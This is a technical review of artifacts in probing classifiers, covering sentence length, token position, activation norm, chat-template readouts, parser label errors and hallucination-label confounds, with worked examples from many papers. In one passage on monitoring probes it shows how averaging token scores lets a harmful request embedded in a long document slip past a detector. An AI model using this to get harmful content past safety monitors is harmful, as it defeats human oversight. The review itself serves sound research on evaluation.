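| Length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 100 | 22.7 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.9 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 0.2 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 |
| Depth of the sentence's grammatical tree | 17.9 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 |
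| Sequence of its top-level phrases | 5.0 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Whether two neighbouring words changed places | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 50.3 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Singular or plural object | 50.0 | 50.1 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 |
| Whether one noun or verb is an intruder | 50.0 | 50.2 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
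| Whether two joined clauses changed places | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 |

(Accuracy in percent. The probes on vectors are mostly MLPs. The word-count baseline is a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word separately.)

Tree depth is the number of steps from the top of the grammatical tree to its deepest word. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so a probe that uses only length would normally do well. Conneau and colleagues chose sentences so that length and depth were no longer correlated. One example is a 22-word sentence with a depth of only 5, which lists "my past, my fears, and my thoughts". The control worked, since length alone scores 18.1%, close to the 17.9% from always guessing the most common depth.

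Controlling for length didn't remove every cue. Averaged word vectors reach 37.1%, although they don't record word order and so can't contain the tree. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vectors carry general features such as part of speech, and that the mix of these in a sentence hints at its structure. Length can also be informative when combined with such features. A sentence with three verbs in 10 words is probably built differently from one with three verbs in 28, even in a dataset where length alone predicts nothing.

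They didn't apply this control everywhere. Length alone gives 56.5% on tense and nearly twice the baseline on top-level phrases. The vectors score much higher on both, but length contributes somewhat.

The labels also contain an artifact, since most of the grammatical ones came from a parser, a program that works out sentence structure. One of the researchers checked 200 sentences for each task and found the parser's labels correct for 84% to 88%. A network trained to reproduce the parser's output scored 95.1% on whether the subject was singular or plural, although only 88% of the labels for that task were right. Conneau and colleagues call the network's scores "probably an artifact", because it had learned the parser's mistakes.

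A low score can also mislead. The probe scored between 17% and 23% on word content with the autoencoder's vectors, although the autoencoder was trained to reproduce the words. The vectors must have encoded the words in a form that the probe couldn't easily extract.

### Redundant tense and number

For number, as for tense, Conneau and colleagues made sure that no word was a target in both the training and test sentences. This stops a probe from looking up the target word's label but not from using the rest of the sentence.

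In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb has the same tense as most verbs in the sentence. This figure presumably includes sentences with only one verb. The corresponding figures for the number of the subject and object, compared with the other nouns in the sentence, are 75.9% and 78.7%. In "She smiled when he closed the door", a probe that was not trained on "smiled" as a main verb can infer the past tense from "closed".

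An average of word vectors is well suited to detecting tense. Suppose that, in some direction, the vectors of past-tense verbs have a value of +1, those of present-tense verbs −1, and those of other words 0. The average of n words then has the value (past verbs − present verbs)/n, and a linear probe can identify the majority tense from its sign alone. Word vectors also help with verbs that are new to the probe, because past-tense forms have similar vectors. This is probably why averages score 89.1% and word counts only 77.7%.

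Conneau and colleagues argue that this is an effect of "the redundancies one expects in natural language data", not a confound. They are right that it isn't an artifact, since any new sample of English would have it too.

But whether the redundancy is a confound depends on the claim being made. It does no harm to the claim that the vectors carry information about tense. Conneau and colleagues also say that an encoder must extract information about the main clause to solve these tasks correctly. The redundancy is a serious confound for that claim, since averages have no clause structure and still score 89.1%.

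The tense scores are weak evidence of whether an encoder finds the main verb. Only about 480 of the 10,000 test sentences have a main verb whose tense differs from the majority. The translation encoder beats the average by 1.4 points, or about 140 sentences, which could be anywhere in the test set. A separate score on the 480 would be much more informative, as would a new set of sentences like "She thinks he left".

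For subject number, a rule that always chose the majority number among a sentence's nouns would be right about 76% of the time. Averages score 82.1%, so they must contain other information about number. Verbs are a likely source, because "is" and "are" reveal the subject's number. The translation encoder's lead is almost 9 points, larger than for tense and therefore better evidence of structure, though an untrained network already accounts for nearly 4 of those points.

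### The odd word out

To make the intruder task, Conneau and colleagues replaced one noun or verb in half of the sentences. In one example, "a ploy" became "a spoonful". They picked replacements that formed pairs with the neighbouring words about as common as the original pairs, so that an unusual pair wouldn't reveal the intruder. They also made sure that no replacement word appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

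A classifier that uses word counts scores 38.0% on this task, and one that also counts pairs of words scores 39.9%. With 10,000 test sentences, a classifier with no information would score within about a point of 50%, so these scores are too low to be chance. Reversing all the answers of the first classifier would give 62%. The words do carry information about the label, but the relationship in the test set is the opposite of the one in the training set. Conneau and colleagues therefore misread the 39.9% when they take it as confirmation that superficial cues don't reveal the intruder.

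The rule about replacement words could well be the cause. Suppose all nouns fall into two equal groups, A and B, each sentence has one noun, and the builder takes replacements from A for training and from B for testing.

| Sentences | Nouns from A | Nouns from B |
|---|---|---|
| Training, intact | 50 | 50 |
| Training, modified | 100 | 0 |
| Test, intact | 50 | 50 |
| Test, modified | 0 | 100 |

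A classifier trained on these counts learns to associate A with modified sentences and B with intact ones. On the test set, it gets half of the intact sentences right and none of the modified ones, for an accuracy of 25%. Real sentences contain many other words that weaken the effect, so 38% is plausible. No later study seems to have checked this explanation. If it is right, a control meant to prevent lexical memorization created a new artifact that lowers the accuracy of probes that memorize words.

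The results from the encoders are harder to explain. With max pooling, a recurrent network with random weights scores 73.3%, and six of the seven trained versions score between 73.2% and 73.6%. The seventh, trained on natural language inference, scores 62.1%. With the network's last state as the sentence vector instead of the maximum over positions, the untrained version scores 51.1% and the best trained one scores 55.6%.

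Training therefore adds almost nothing, and the 73% can't be evidence that translation or any other task taught the network which words fit a context. The random network starts from pretrained word vectors, which carry some information about meaning, but averages of the same vectors score only 54.2%. Conneau and colleagues suspect some bias in the architecture but leave the question open. They also compared the untrained network with people on a sample of sentences, 48% of which were intact. People judged 62% to be intact, while the network classified 83% as modified and made mistakes that had no obvious explanation.

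Those last figures don't quite fit the main result of 73%. If 52% of a sample is modified and a classifier flags 83%, it can be right for at most 69% of the sentences, even if it catches every modified one. So the sample probably differed from the full test set. Until somebody explains the 73%, a good score on this task is weak evidence that an encoder represents which words belong together.

### Sentences that defeat word counts

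If the words in natural text predict the label, a researcher can write sentences in which they don't. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) proposed doing this for *semantic roles*, meaning who did what to whom. "The professor recommended the student" and "the student recommended the professor" contain the same words, but the professor does the recommending only in the first. If both kinds of sentence are equally common in the data, a probe can't predict the label just from which words a sentence contains.

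In a small trial, every sentence contained the word "school", and the probe had to classify whether the school was doing something or having something done to it. Two kinds of averaged word vectors scored 48% and 49%. Skip-Thought, a recurrent network trained to predict neighbouring sentences, scored 91%. All three scored 100% when the task was only to detect "school". Ettinger and colleagues point out that with sentences this simple, a rule about word order could give the right answers.

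Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, built a larger version with a program that generates sentences from 14 nouns and verbs, with up to one relative clause each. The role task gives the probe a noun, a verb and a sentence vector, and asks whether the noun performs the verb. The negation task names one of two verbs and asks whether the sentence negates it. They added several checks:

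- They held out some noun–verb combinations for the test set, and for negation some of the adverbs that stand before the verbs.
- They replaced the sentence vectors, and then the vectors for the named words, with random ones. Both left the probe at chance.
- They ran every task on averaged word vectors. If averages beat chance on a task that requires word order, the words must be giving something away, and the builder has to change the data.

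| Sentence vectors | Two-word content | Order | Semantic role | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Autoencoder | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| InferSent (trained on inference) | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

Averaged word embeddings score 55.0% on the order task, compared with 70% for Adi and colleagues on Wikipedia. With 1,000 test items, 55.0% is still a little above chance, which Ettinger and colleagues attribute to a slight bias from always pairing a noun with a verb. The norm of an averaged embedding also carries sentence length, and the MLP probe could use it, so a score near 50% is evidence against a length cue as well as a word cue.

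It doesn't rule out cues that depend on order. The 99% on negation is impressive, and the adverbs prevent a probe from only checking whether "not" stands next to the verb. But as Ettinger and colleagues note, the encoders may link "not" to the next verb, whatever comes in between. That works in these sentences but fails when another clause separates the two, as in "The professor did not, as the student claimed, help". The role scores suggest that such strategies matter, because identifying roles takes more than a rule about the next word when the data mixes active, passive and relative clauses, and no encoder exceeded 64%.

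*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018) applies the same principle to inference. It uses comparisons such as "Anna is more patient than Ben", where swapping the names turns an entailment into a contradiction. The paper also argues against attributing an encoder's whole advantage over averaged word embeddings to word order. Averaging also loses some information about the words themselves, so part of the advantage may come from retaining that information. The paper instead proposes comparing how a model treats two sentences with the same words.

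When sentences are generated from 14 nouns and verbs and a handful of structures, a probe can succeed by learning patterns specific to the generator, so a good result may not extend to ordinary text.

### The choice of classifier and training size

Results can depend on how a researcher trains the probe, even with the same data and encoders. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) ranked seven encoders on nine tasks, most of them from the set by Conneau and colleagues. They used four kinds of classifier and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences, and measured how strongly the encoders' scores correlated between settings.

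For logistic regression, MLPs and random forests (which combine many decision trees), the average correlation between two training sizes was 0.8 or higher. For Naive Bayes, it was below 0.7. The average correlation between logistic regression and MLPs was 0.79, but between logistic regression and Naive Bayes it was only 0.20. Two researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same vectors about which of two encoders records grammar better.

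The smallest and largest sizes were the least stable. Conneau and colleagues used the largest, 100,000, which is also the default in SentEval, the toolkit that distributes their tasks. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences agreed best with the other settings, though several others came close. Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking this "region of stability" for a region of truth. That warning matters especially for artifacts, because four classifiers that all relied on sentence length would agree very well. Seven encoders is also a small sample for estimating a correlation.

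They then applied the stable setting to Turkish, Russian and Georgian, and found that the English results mostly didn't carry over. This may partly reflect real differences between the languages, since English has little inflection and a fairly fixed word order. But the datasets also differ. The English dataset for subject number has 100,000 sentences, split equally between the classes. The Turkish one has about 4,100 sentences, with five times as many in one class as in the other, so always predicting the more common class would score 83%.

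*No Training Required: Exploring Random Encoders for Sentence Classification* notes that two well-known encoders, InferSent and Skip-Thought, differ in their word vectors, architecture and training task. If one does better, it's hard to say which difference is responsible.

### Length in current text embeddings

Current embedding models are transformers and usually *normalise* their output, scaling every vector to a norm of 1. This removes the length cue from the norm, but if the word vectors have a shared mean μ, the direction of the sentence vector still depends on sentence length.

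In the formula above, the part of an average that lies along μ has the same expected size for any n, while the rest shrinks as n grows. The averages for longer texts therefore point more nearly in the direction of μ. With |μ| = 1 and σ = 3, the cosine similarity between an average and μ is about 1/√(1 + 9/n), which is 0.71 for 9 words and 0.89 for 36. After normalisation, that cosine is the vector's component along μ, so a linear probe can detect a length cue that previously needed a non-linear one.

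Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, tested 38 models and found that each adds nearly the same vector to every sentence's embedding. Removing the component in that direction reliably improved classification for 29 of the models and worsened it for none.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that the average cosine similarity between texts rose with their length in two of three models. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, and compared the comments at each length. With DeBERTa, a language model whose token vectors they averaged, the average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, a model trained for sentence similarity, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.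 Cutting a comment also removes content, so this isn't purely an effect of length, but the comments and their authors were the same throughout.

They also found, as the formula predicts, that longer comments tend to have vectors closer to the mean direction of the whole corpus. The correlation between this closeness and log length was 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE. The formula can only fit loosely, because a transformer's token vectors depend on each other. The strength of the effect also depends on the model, since mpnet's similarities barely changed.

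Comment length had produced a false finding in an earlier study by Liu, which reported that conservative comments became more alike after December 2022. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any month and either political side, and the replacements reproduced 81% of the effect. The comments' average length had fallen for years and then levelled off, and the similarity measure had changed with it.

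Subtracting the mean vector is only a partial remedy. After Liu and Shu subtracted it from DeBERTa's vectors and rescaled them, the similarity was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each occupy their own region of the space, which a probe could still detect.

*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) concludes that no single embedding entry is strongly tied to length. It correlates each of 368 entries with text length, relative to the original text, over 4,410 examples. The correlations centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. By contrast, *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) mentions length as one of the shallow features that single entries may encode.

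The correlations in the summarization paper offer little reassurance that probes aren't using sentence length. If length were unrelated to the embedding entries and the examples were independent, the correlations would have a standard deviation of about 1/√4410, or 0.015. The observed standard deviation is 13 times that. A probe can also combine entries. If 20 mutually uncorrelated entries each have a correlation of 0.2 with length, a linear combination of them accounts for 20 × 0.2² = 80% of the variance in length.

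Length also affects how well a probe can detect other properties. *ALEE* (2026) tests whether embedding models detect a change of meaning in a single sentence. Their average performance was 15.4% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences on one of its datasets and 16.0% lower on another, although the change was no bigger. Adi and colleagues had earlier found that single words became harder to detect in every kind of sentence vector they tested as the sentences grew longer. When the sentence vector is an average of word vectors, replacing one word among n moves it by only 1/n of the difference between the two words' vectors. Longer texts can therefore lower a probe's score on one dataset relative to another, even if neither dataset has an artifact and the network handles the property equally well in both.

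## Sequence length, token position and activation norm in language-model probes

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, whereas a sentence encoder produces one per sentence. The researcher therefore has to choose a readout position, and the choice matters whenever the texts with one label are longer than the rest. The last token of a long text has a later position than that of a short one, and an average over a long text covers more tokens. Either difference can give the probe information about text length.

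### How position gets into the activations

Tokens in a transformer exchange information through *attention heads*. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it can attend to. Averages ignore order, so the model also needs information about position. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position and adds it to the vector of the token there, so a linear probe can read the position directly. The Llama and Qwen models use *rotary* encoding, which rotates the vectors that a head compares by an angle proportional to their positions. This lets the weights depend on the distance between two tokens without adding anything to the tokens' own vectors.

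Position gets into those vectors anyway, because attention in these models is *causal*, meaning that a token sees only itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a head gives equal weight to everything it can see. Its output at position t is

oₜ = (1/t)(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₜ)

where vᵢ is the head's vector for token i. If v₁ has a component of 1 in some direction and the others have a component of about 0, then oₜ has a component of 1/t. That is 0.1 at the 10th token and 0.02 at the 50th. Real heads are rarely this uniform, but one that comes close is enough to give later layers a position signal. At the last token, position is the same thing as length.

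### The outsized first token

The first token attends only to itself, so if every text starts with the same marker, the marker's activation is the same vector in every text.

In many models, the first token's activation vector has a very large norm. An attention head's weights have to add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful to it, and many heads put the spare weight on the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, note that when they remove all the context from some models, particularly Llama, the one remaining token behaves strangely and can acquire a massive norm. So the large norm seems to depend more on the token being first than on which word it is.

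*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured how much activation norms vary three quarters of the way through seven models. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for three of these models, averaged over ten text collections.

| Tokens measured | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
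|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last one in the prompt | 52.7% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| The whole prompt | 99.6% | 140.0% | 478.8% |
| The model's output | 21.1% | 12.5% | 11.0% |

The much higher figures for whole prompts come mostly from the start of the prompt. In a 100-token prompt, one token with a norm 94 times that of every other token would produce a variation of about 479%. Gemma's norms vary a lot even at the last token, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to where its architecture places the normalization steps.

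### What each readout does with a length difference

Suppose a researcher averages the activations over all n tokens of a text, including the first. The first token's activation has a norm of 400, and the others have norms of about 10 and average out to roughly zero in the first token's direction. The average over all n tokens then has a component of about 400/n in that direction.

Texts of 16 to 24 tokens then have components from 25 down to 16.7, and texts of 32 to 48 tokens have components from 12.5 down to 8.3. If the shorter texts all have one label and the longer texts the other, a linear probe with its threshold at 15 separates the labels perfectly without any information about what the texts say. Averaged word vectors shrink with length because many different vectors partly cancel. Here, averaging divides a single fixed vector by the number of tokens, so a linear probe only has to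 find that vector's direction.

Scaling the average to unit norm afterwards doesn't help much. If the average of the other tokens has a norm of 5 and is at right angles to the first token's vector, the cosine between the text's average and the first token's vector is 0.97 for 20 tokens, 0.90 for 40 and 0.37 for 200. The direction therefore still depends on the text's length. Scaling each token to unit norm before averaging helps more, because the first token then counts no more than any other, though its weight of 1/n still varies with length.

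The simplest fix is to leave the first token out of the average. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false answers, does this by averaging only over the tokens of the model's response. A token that appears once in every response, such as a closing marker, would still have a weight of 1/n in a response of n tokens, and each token's activation would still carry its own position signal.

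Reading only the last token avoids dilution, but that token's activation still depends on its position. Its component in the direction of the uniform head above is 0.05 in a 20-token text and 0.025 in a 40-token text.

Monitoring probes commonly score every token and flag a text if the highest score passes a threshold. Longer texts are therefore more likely to be flagged, because they have more tokens that could pass it. If each harmless token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, independently of the others, the probe wrongly flags 9.5% of harmless texts with 100 tokens and 86% of those with 2,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real rate will rise more slowly with length.

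A probe can therefore do well on short texts and fail on long ones even if the model represents the target property equally well in both, so probes meant for long inputs need to be tested on them. Taking the maximum token score causes false alarms on long texts, while averaging the scores causes misses. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 50-token request, the average is (100 − 30)/50 = 1.4, and the probe flags it. In a 1,000-token document containing the same 20 tokens, the average is (100 − 980)/1,000 = −0.88, and the probe lets it through. A last-token probe depends on the model carrying the information forward to the end of the text, and short texts don't test whether it does so in long ones.

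### Probes that see only the norm

A researcher might try to rule out such cues by checking whether the activation norm predicts the label. Aparin and Gaintseva ran this check in a study of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding to its activations. They trained linear probes on the raw activation h, the unit-length vector h/‖h‖ and the norm ‖h‖ alone. The table shows the range of probe accuracy across the seven models.

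| Dataset (target property) | Raw activation | Unit length | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 57.6–86.0 | 58.4–85.5 | 50.5–57.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 71.6–92.8 | 71.0–93.0 | 45.2–53.4 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 65.9–84.0 | 65.0–84.5 | 46.6–56.8 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 75.4–91.2 | 74.5–91.0 | 47.9–55.1 |

(Accuracy in percent.)

Scaling activations to unit length changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points for every model and dataset, including for Gemma, whose norms vary the most. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that models represent these concepts mainly in the direction of the activations, and the evidence is good for these four datasets. On TruthfulQA, the norm-only probes scored above 50% for all seven models, with an average of 54%, so there may be a weak signal. The seven results aren't independent, because the models share the same questions.

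The experiment doesn't rule out a length artifact in datasets where one label has longer texts. Its own datasets cover truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and if the two labels in each have similar lengths, there was no length difference for the norm to reflect. Aparin and Gaintseva computed their steering directions at the last prompt token, and if their probes used the same position, the first token's norm could hardly have affected them. Averaging over the whole prompt could give a different result.

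Activations can encode sequence length in their direction even when their norm doesn't reflect it. In the averaging example above, a probe on vectors scaled to unit norm could still recover length from the direction, and so could a last-token probe if a position signal lies along some direction. A norm-only score near 50% shows that no threshold on the norm predicts the label, but it doesn't rule out a length cue.

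The model may still be sensitive to the norm. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered strongly while holding the direction fixed, making the activations 20% longer cut *perplexity*, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, but had little effect on the concept they were steering.

### The end of the text or the end of the template

The last token of a chat model's input often belongs to the *chat template*, which adds markers around each message to show whose turn it is. A researcher who takes the final activation then gets the activation at the template's last token rather than the text's.

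Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, trained probes on activations from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to distinguish short-term choices from long-term ones. Each example joined a question, such as what an organization should focus on, to one of two answers, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or "Culture-building and capability development". They first read the activation at position −1, the newline after the tag that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same token in every prompt. When they moved the readout to the last token of the answer, the best probe's accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2%, and the norm of the steering vector they derived rose from 2.62 to 30.30.

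The probe used 300 pairs of examples, with a fifth of the pairs held out for testing. On those 120 test examples, errors fell from roughly eight to one. The improvement is probably real, but choosing the best of 36 layers by test accuracy somewhat inflates both accuracy figures.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the vector from the newline "essentially normalized noise", which can't be right if a probe predicts the label from it with 93% accuracy. The newline is the same token with the same role in every prompt, so any information that distinguishes the examples must have reached it through attention. The vector from the last token of the answer also encodes which token it is. At layer 0, where the network has done very little processing, the probe at that position already scored about 80%, so the final words of the answers probably reveal a good deal about the label.

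The control with shuffled labels doesn't rule out a telltale word. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, which shows that the real labels correlate with something in the activations, but that could be the word itself. A second dataset, with different vocabulary and answers that mention time explicitly, provides better evidence. The probe from the best layer scored above 95% on it without further training.

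Which token to read therefore depends on the claim. A researcher can use the end of the answer to test whether the vectors distinguish the two kinds of answer. The template tokens may be better for testing a claim about what the model has computed before it replies. In a separate experiment with investment choices, Rios-Sialer and colleagues plotted activations at the tokens between the user's turn and the assistant's. Activations grouped by the model's own preferences overlapped heavily at the first of these tokens and separated cleanly by the last.

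A fixed offset from the end doesn't select the same kind of token in every model. In the Qwen template, five tokens follow the text, so the text's last token is at −6. In a template with a single closing marker, the text's last token is at −2, and −6 is a word four tokens earlier. The count also changes if the software doesn't add the opening of the assistant's turn, or if the model writes a reasoning block of variable length before its answer. A difference between two models at "position −1" may therefore come from comparing a newline with a word. Rios-Sialer and colleagues avoid the problem by finding the marker that closes the user's turn and stepping back one token. If the offset selects a text token for one label and a template token for the other, it creates an artifact even when the texts are well matched.

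### Longer answers and wrong answers

Length matters a great deal in detecting *hallucinations*, answers that sound plausible but are false or unsupported. Researchers often let a model answer freely, label each answer and then look for the label in the activations. The length of each answer then depends on what the model generates, and the researchers haven't balanced it across labels.

Part of the connection between answer length and hallucination labels can come from the labelling rule. A common rule uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Let P be the share of the answer's words that belong to this series and R the share of the reference's words. The score is F = 2PR/(P + R), and many studies count an answer as a hallucination if F is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Neil Armstrong". An answer of just those two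 words scores 1. A correct sentence of n words that contains the name has R = 1 and P = 2/n, so F = 4/(n + 2). At 12 words the score is 0.286, so the rule marks a correct answer as a hallucination.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined this problem with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of questions. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. Repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times, which adds no new claims, raised a detection AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964. *AUROC* is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer, so guessing would give 0.5.

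They then replaced ROUGE-L with a language model as judge, which agreed much better with people. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers, a standard detector, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on the same dataset. (The paper describes this as a drop of 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower figure. Relative to the original score it is 31%.)

Length still predicted the judge's labels. The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the three datasets and its correlation with answer length. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers disagree in meaning, and Eigenscore measures how much the activations for those answers spread out.

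| Detector | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 | – | – |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 | – | – |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.841 | −0.423 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.436 | 0.631 |

None of these detectors is a trained probe, but Eigenscore uses activations, and its close correlation with length shows how easily an activation-based method can end up measuring length. A trained probe has more opportunity to do so, because its training rewards any feature that predicts the label.

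*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out that if the labelling rule makes mistakes on long answers and the detector also reacts to length, the detector gets credit for agreeing with the mistakes. In its experiments, length baselines did about as well as other methods when the labels came from overlapping words or similar embeddings, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. These results partly agree with *The Illusion of Progress*, which stresses how competitive length is under a judge. In that paper's results for Llama, the length of a single answer also came last, while length measured over several answers did better, with an AUROC of 0.721 for the average and 0.751 for the standard deviation. Both papers support running a length baseline and show that its strength depends on the labels.

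Length can also predict hallucination even when the labels are correct. Suppose each statement in an answer independently has a 20% chance of being false, and an answer is labeled as hallucinated if it contains any false statement. An answer with one statement then has a 20% chance of getting that label, one with five statements has a 67% chance, and one with fifteen has a 96% chance. A probe that used only length would predict the label well, even though each statement in a longer answer is just as likely to be true as one in a shorter answer.

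*HalluCXR* (2026), which tests models that interpret chest X-rays, found that longer responses generally contained hallucinations more often. The rate rose from 34.6% for responses of 173 to 413 characters to 97.3% for those of 1,881 or more. The very shortest responses were an exception at 59.1%, because one model gave short and often wrong answers. A logistic regression on length alone reached an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, the type of question and one other feature raised it only to 0.858. Length without a regression scored 0.782. A logistic function of one number can't change the ranking, so the regression must have used somewhat different data or a transformed length. On narrow questions with uniformly short answers, length was useless, with an AUROC of 0.449.

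A good probe score on freely generated answers is therefore hard to interpret without a length baseline. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods. On HaluBench, a dataset of such answers, supervised probes that read the last token reached a best AUROC of 0.911, and those that average over the response reached 0.915. A text-only baseline stayed near 0.5, but it compares the wording of answers, so its score doesn't measure how well length alone would have done.

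### Controls and what they miss

Normalizing activations to unit norm removes the norm as a cue and reduces accuracy only slightly. The direction of the activations can still encode sequence length, so normalization is a weak control for it.

In *length matching*, the researcher selects or writes examples so that both labels have the same distribution of lengths, counted in the model's own tokens. Matching only the average length is not enough. If all the texts with one label have 50 tokens, and half of the texts with the other label have 10 and half have 90, both labels average 50 tokens. But a mean readout gives each token in a text of n tokens a weight of 1/n. Across texts, this weight averages 0.020 for the first label and 0.056 for the second, so the readout still separates them.

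Rios-Sialer and colleagues had two language models rate each pair of answers on several criteria, including character length, and revised or discarded pairs whose average rating fell below 3.5 out of 5. Because the ratings were averaged, a pair with clearly different lengths could pass if it did well on the other criteria. Equal character counts also don't guarantee equal token counts. Even texts matched exactly in length can differ in where the telling words appear, for example early with one label and late with the other.

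A *position-matched readout* takes the activation at the same token number in every text, say the 20th. This removes position as a cue, but the 20th token may end a short text and fall mid-sentence in a long one, so the probe can learn to recognise endings. Reading the final word of every text avoids this, but the word's position then varies with text length. Position and role in the text can both be matched only when the texts are equally long. Cutting all texts to 20 tokens makes their lengths equal, but it leaves some texts unfinished and might remove the part that justifies the label.

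The remaining option is to keep the lengths as they are and treat length as a *covariate*, a variable that the analysis accounts for separately. One way is to give a classifier the length ℓ, then add the activation and see how much the score on held-out data improves:

p(y = 1 | h, ℓ) = σ(w · h + cℓ + b)

Another method is to predict each entry of the activation from length and subtract the prediction before training the probe. Both methods depend on the assumed shape of the relationship between length and activation. The 400/n component from earlier has values of 40, 20 and 10 for texts of 10, 20 and 40 tokens. Subtracting the best straight line in n leaves about 4.3, −6.4 and 2.1, so a probe could still pick out the texts of medium length. Including 1/n in the prediction would fix this case, but a transformer can encode length in other ways.

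Scoring a probe separately within narrow ranges of length avoids assuming any particular shape for the effect of length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) splits its examples into four equal groups by length and reports AUROCs of 0.966, 0.965, 0.980 and 0.955 for its detector, the Latent Critic. The base rate rose from 0.447 in the shortest group to 0.697 in the longest, so guessing from the group alone would give an AUROC of about 0.59. Length can't account for most of the detector's performance, because the detector scores well among answers of similar length. But the paper's claim that the results prove there is no confounding by length is too strong. Length still varies from 174 to 854 characters within the longest group, and in the longest tenth of the answers the AUROC was 0.865 ± 0.080, with only 31 examples.

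A probe's accuracy can also be compared with the accuracy of guessing from position alone. Rios-Sialer and colleagues probed for errors in 1,250 chains of mathematical reasoning with two to four steps. Each chain had no error, an error at step 1 or an error at step 2, and the probe had to tell whether an error had occurred so far. If the three kinds of chain are equally common and each step counts as one example, an error has occurred in a third of the examples at step 1 and in two thirds of the later ones. Guessing from the step number alone would then be right 67% of the time. The probe scored 95%, so it must have used more than the step number. Scoring each step separately would show how much more.

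Scoring within length ranges requires enough examples of both labels in each range. In *HalluCXR*, fewer than 3% of the longest fifth of responses were free of hallucinations, which leaves very few correct answers to compare with the wrong ones.

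## Templates and prompt formats that give away the label

Templates help researchers avoid uneven lengths and stray words, because they produce examples that are alike in almost everything except the property of interest. If each label has its own template, though, a probe only has to recognise the template to predict the label. Using one template for every example prevents this, but the words in its slots can still reveal the label, and the probe may learn a rule that holds only inside that template.

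### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from one template

*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), is a widely used set of template sentences about English grammar. It has 67 tasks, each with 1,000 sentence pairs about one grammatical contrast. A program fills a template from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items to make an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one. The two sentences are equally long and differ in at most one vocabulary item, or only in word order. For example, "There was a rug disappearing" is acceptable and "There was every rug disappearing" is not, because a phrase with "every" can't follow "there was" in this way.

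BLiMP's sentence pairs were meant for testing language models without training a classifier, not for probing. A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Warstadt and colleagues chose this method because researchers who train a classifier on labelled sentences cannot distinguish what the network knows from what the classifier learned from the labels. BLiMP has only a test set, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) notes, so anyone who trains a probe on it has to take the training sentences from the same templates as the test sentences.

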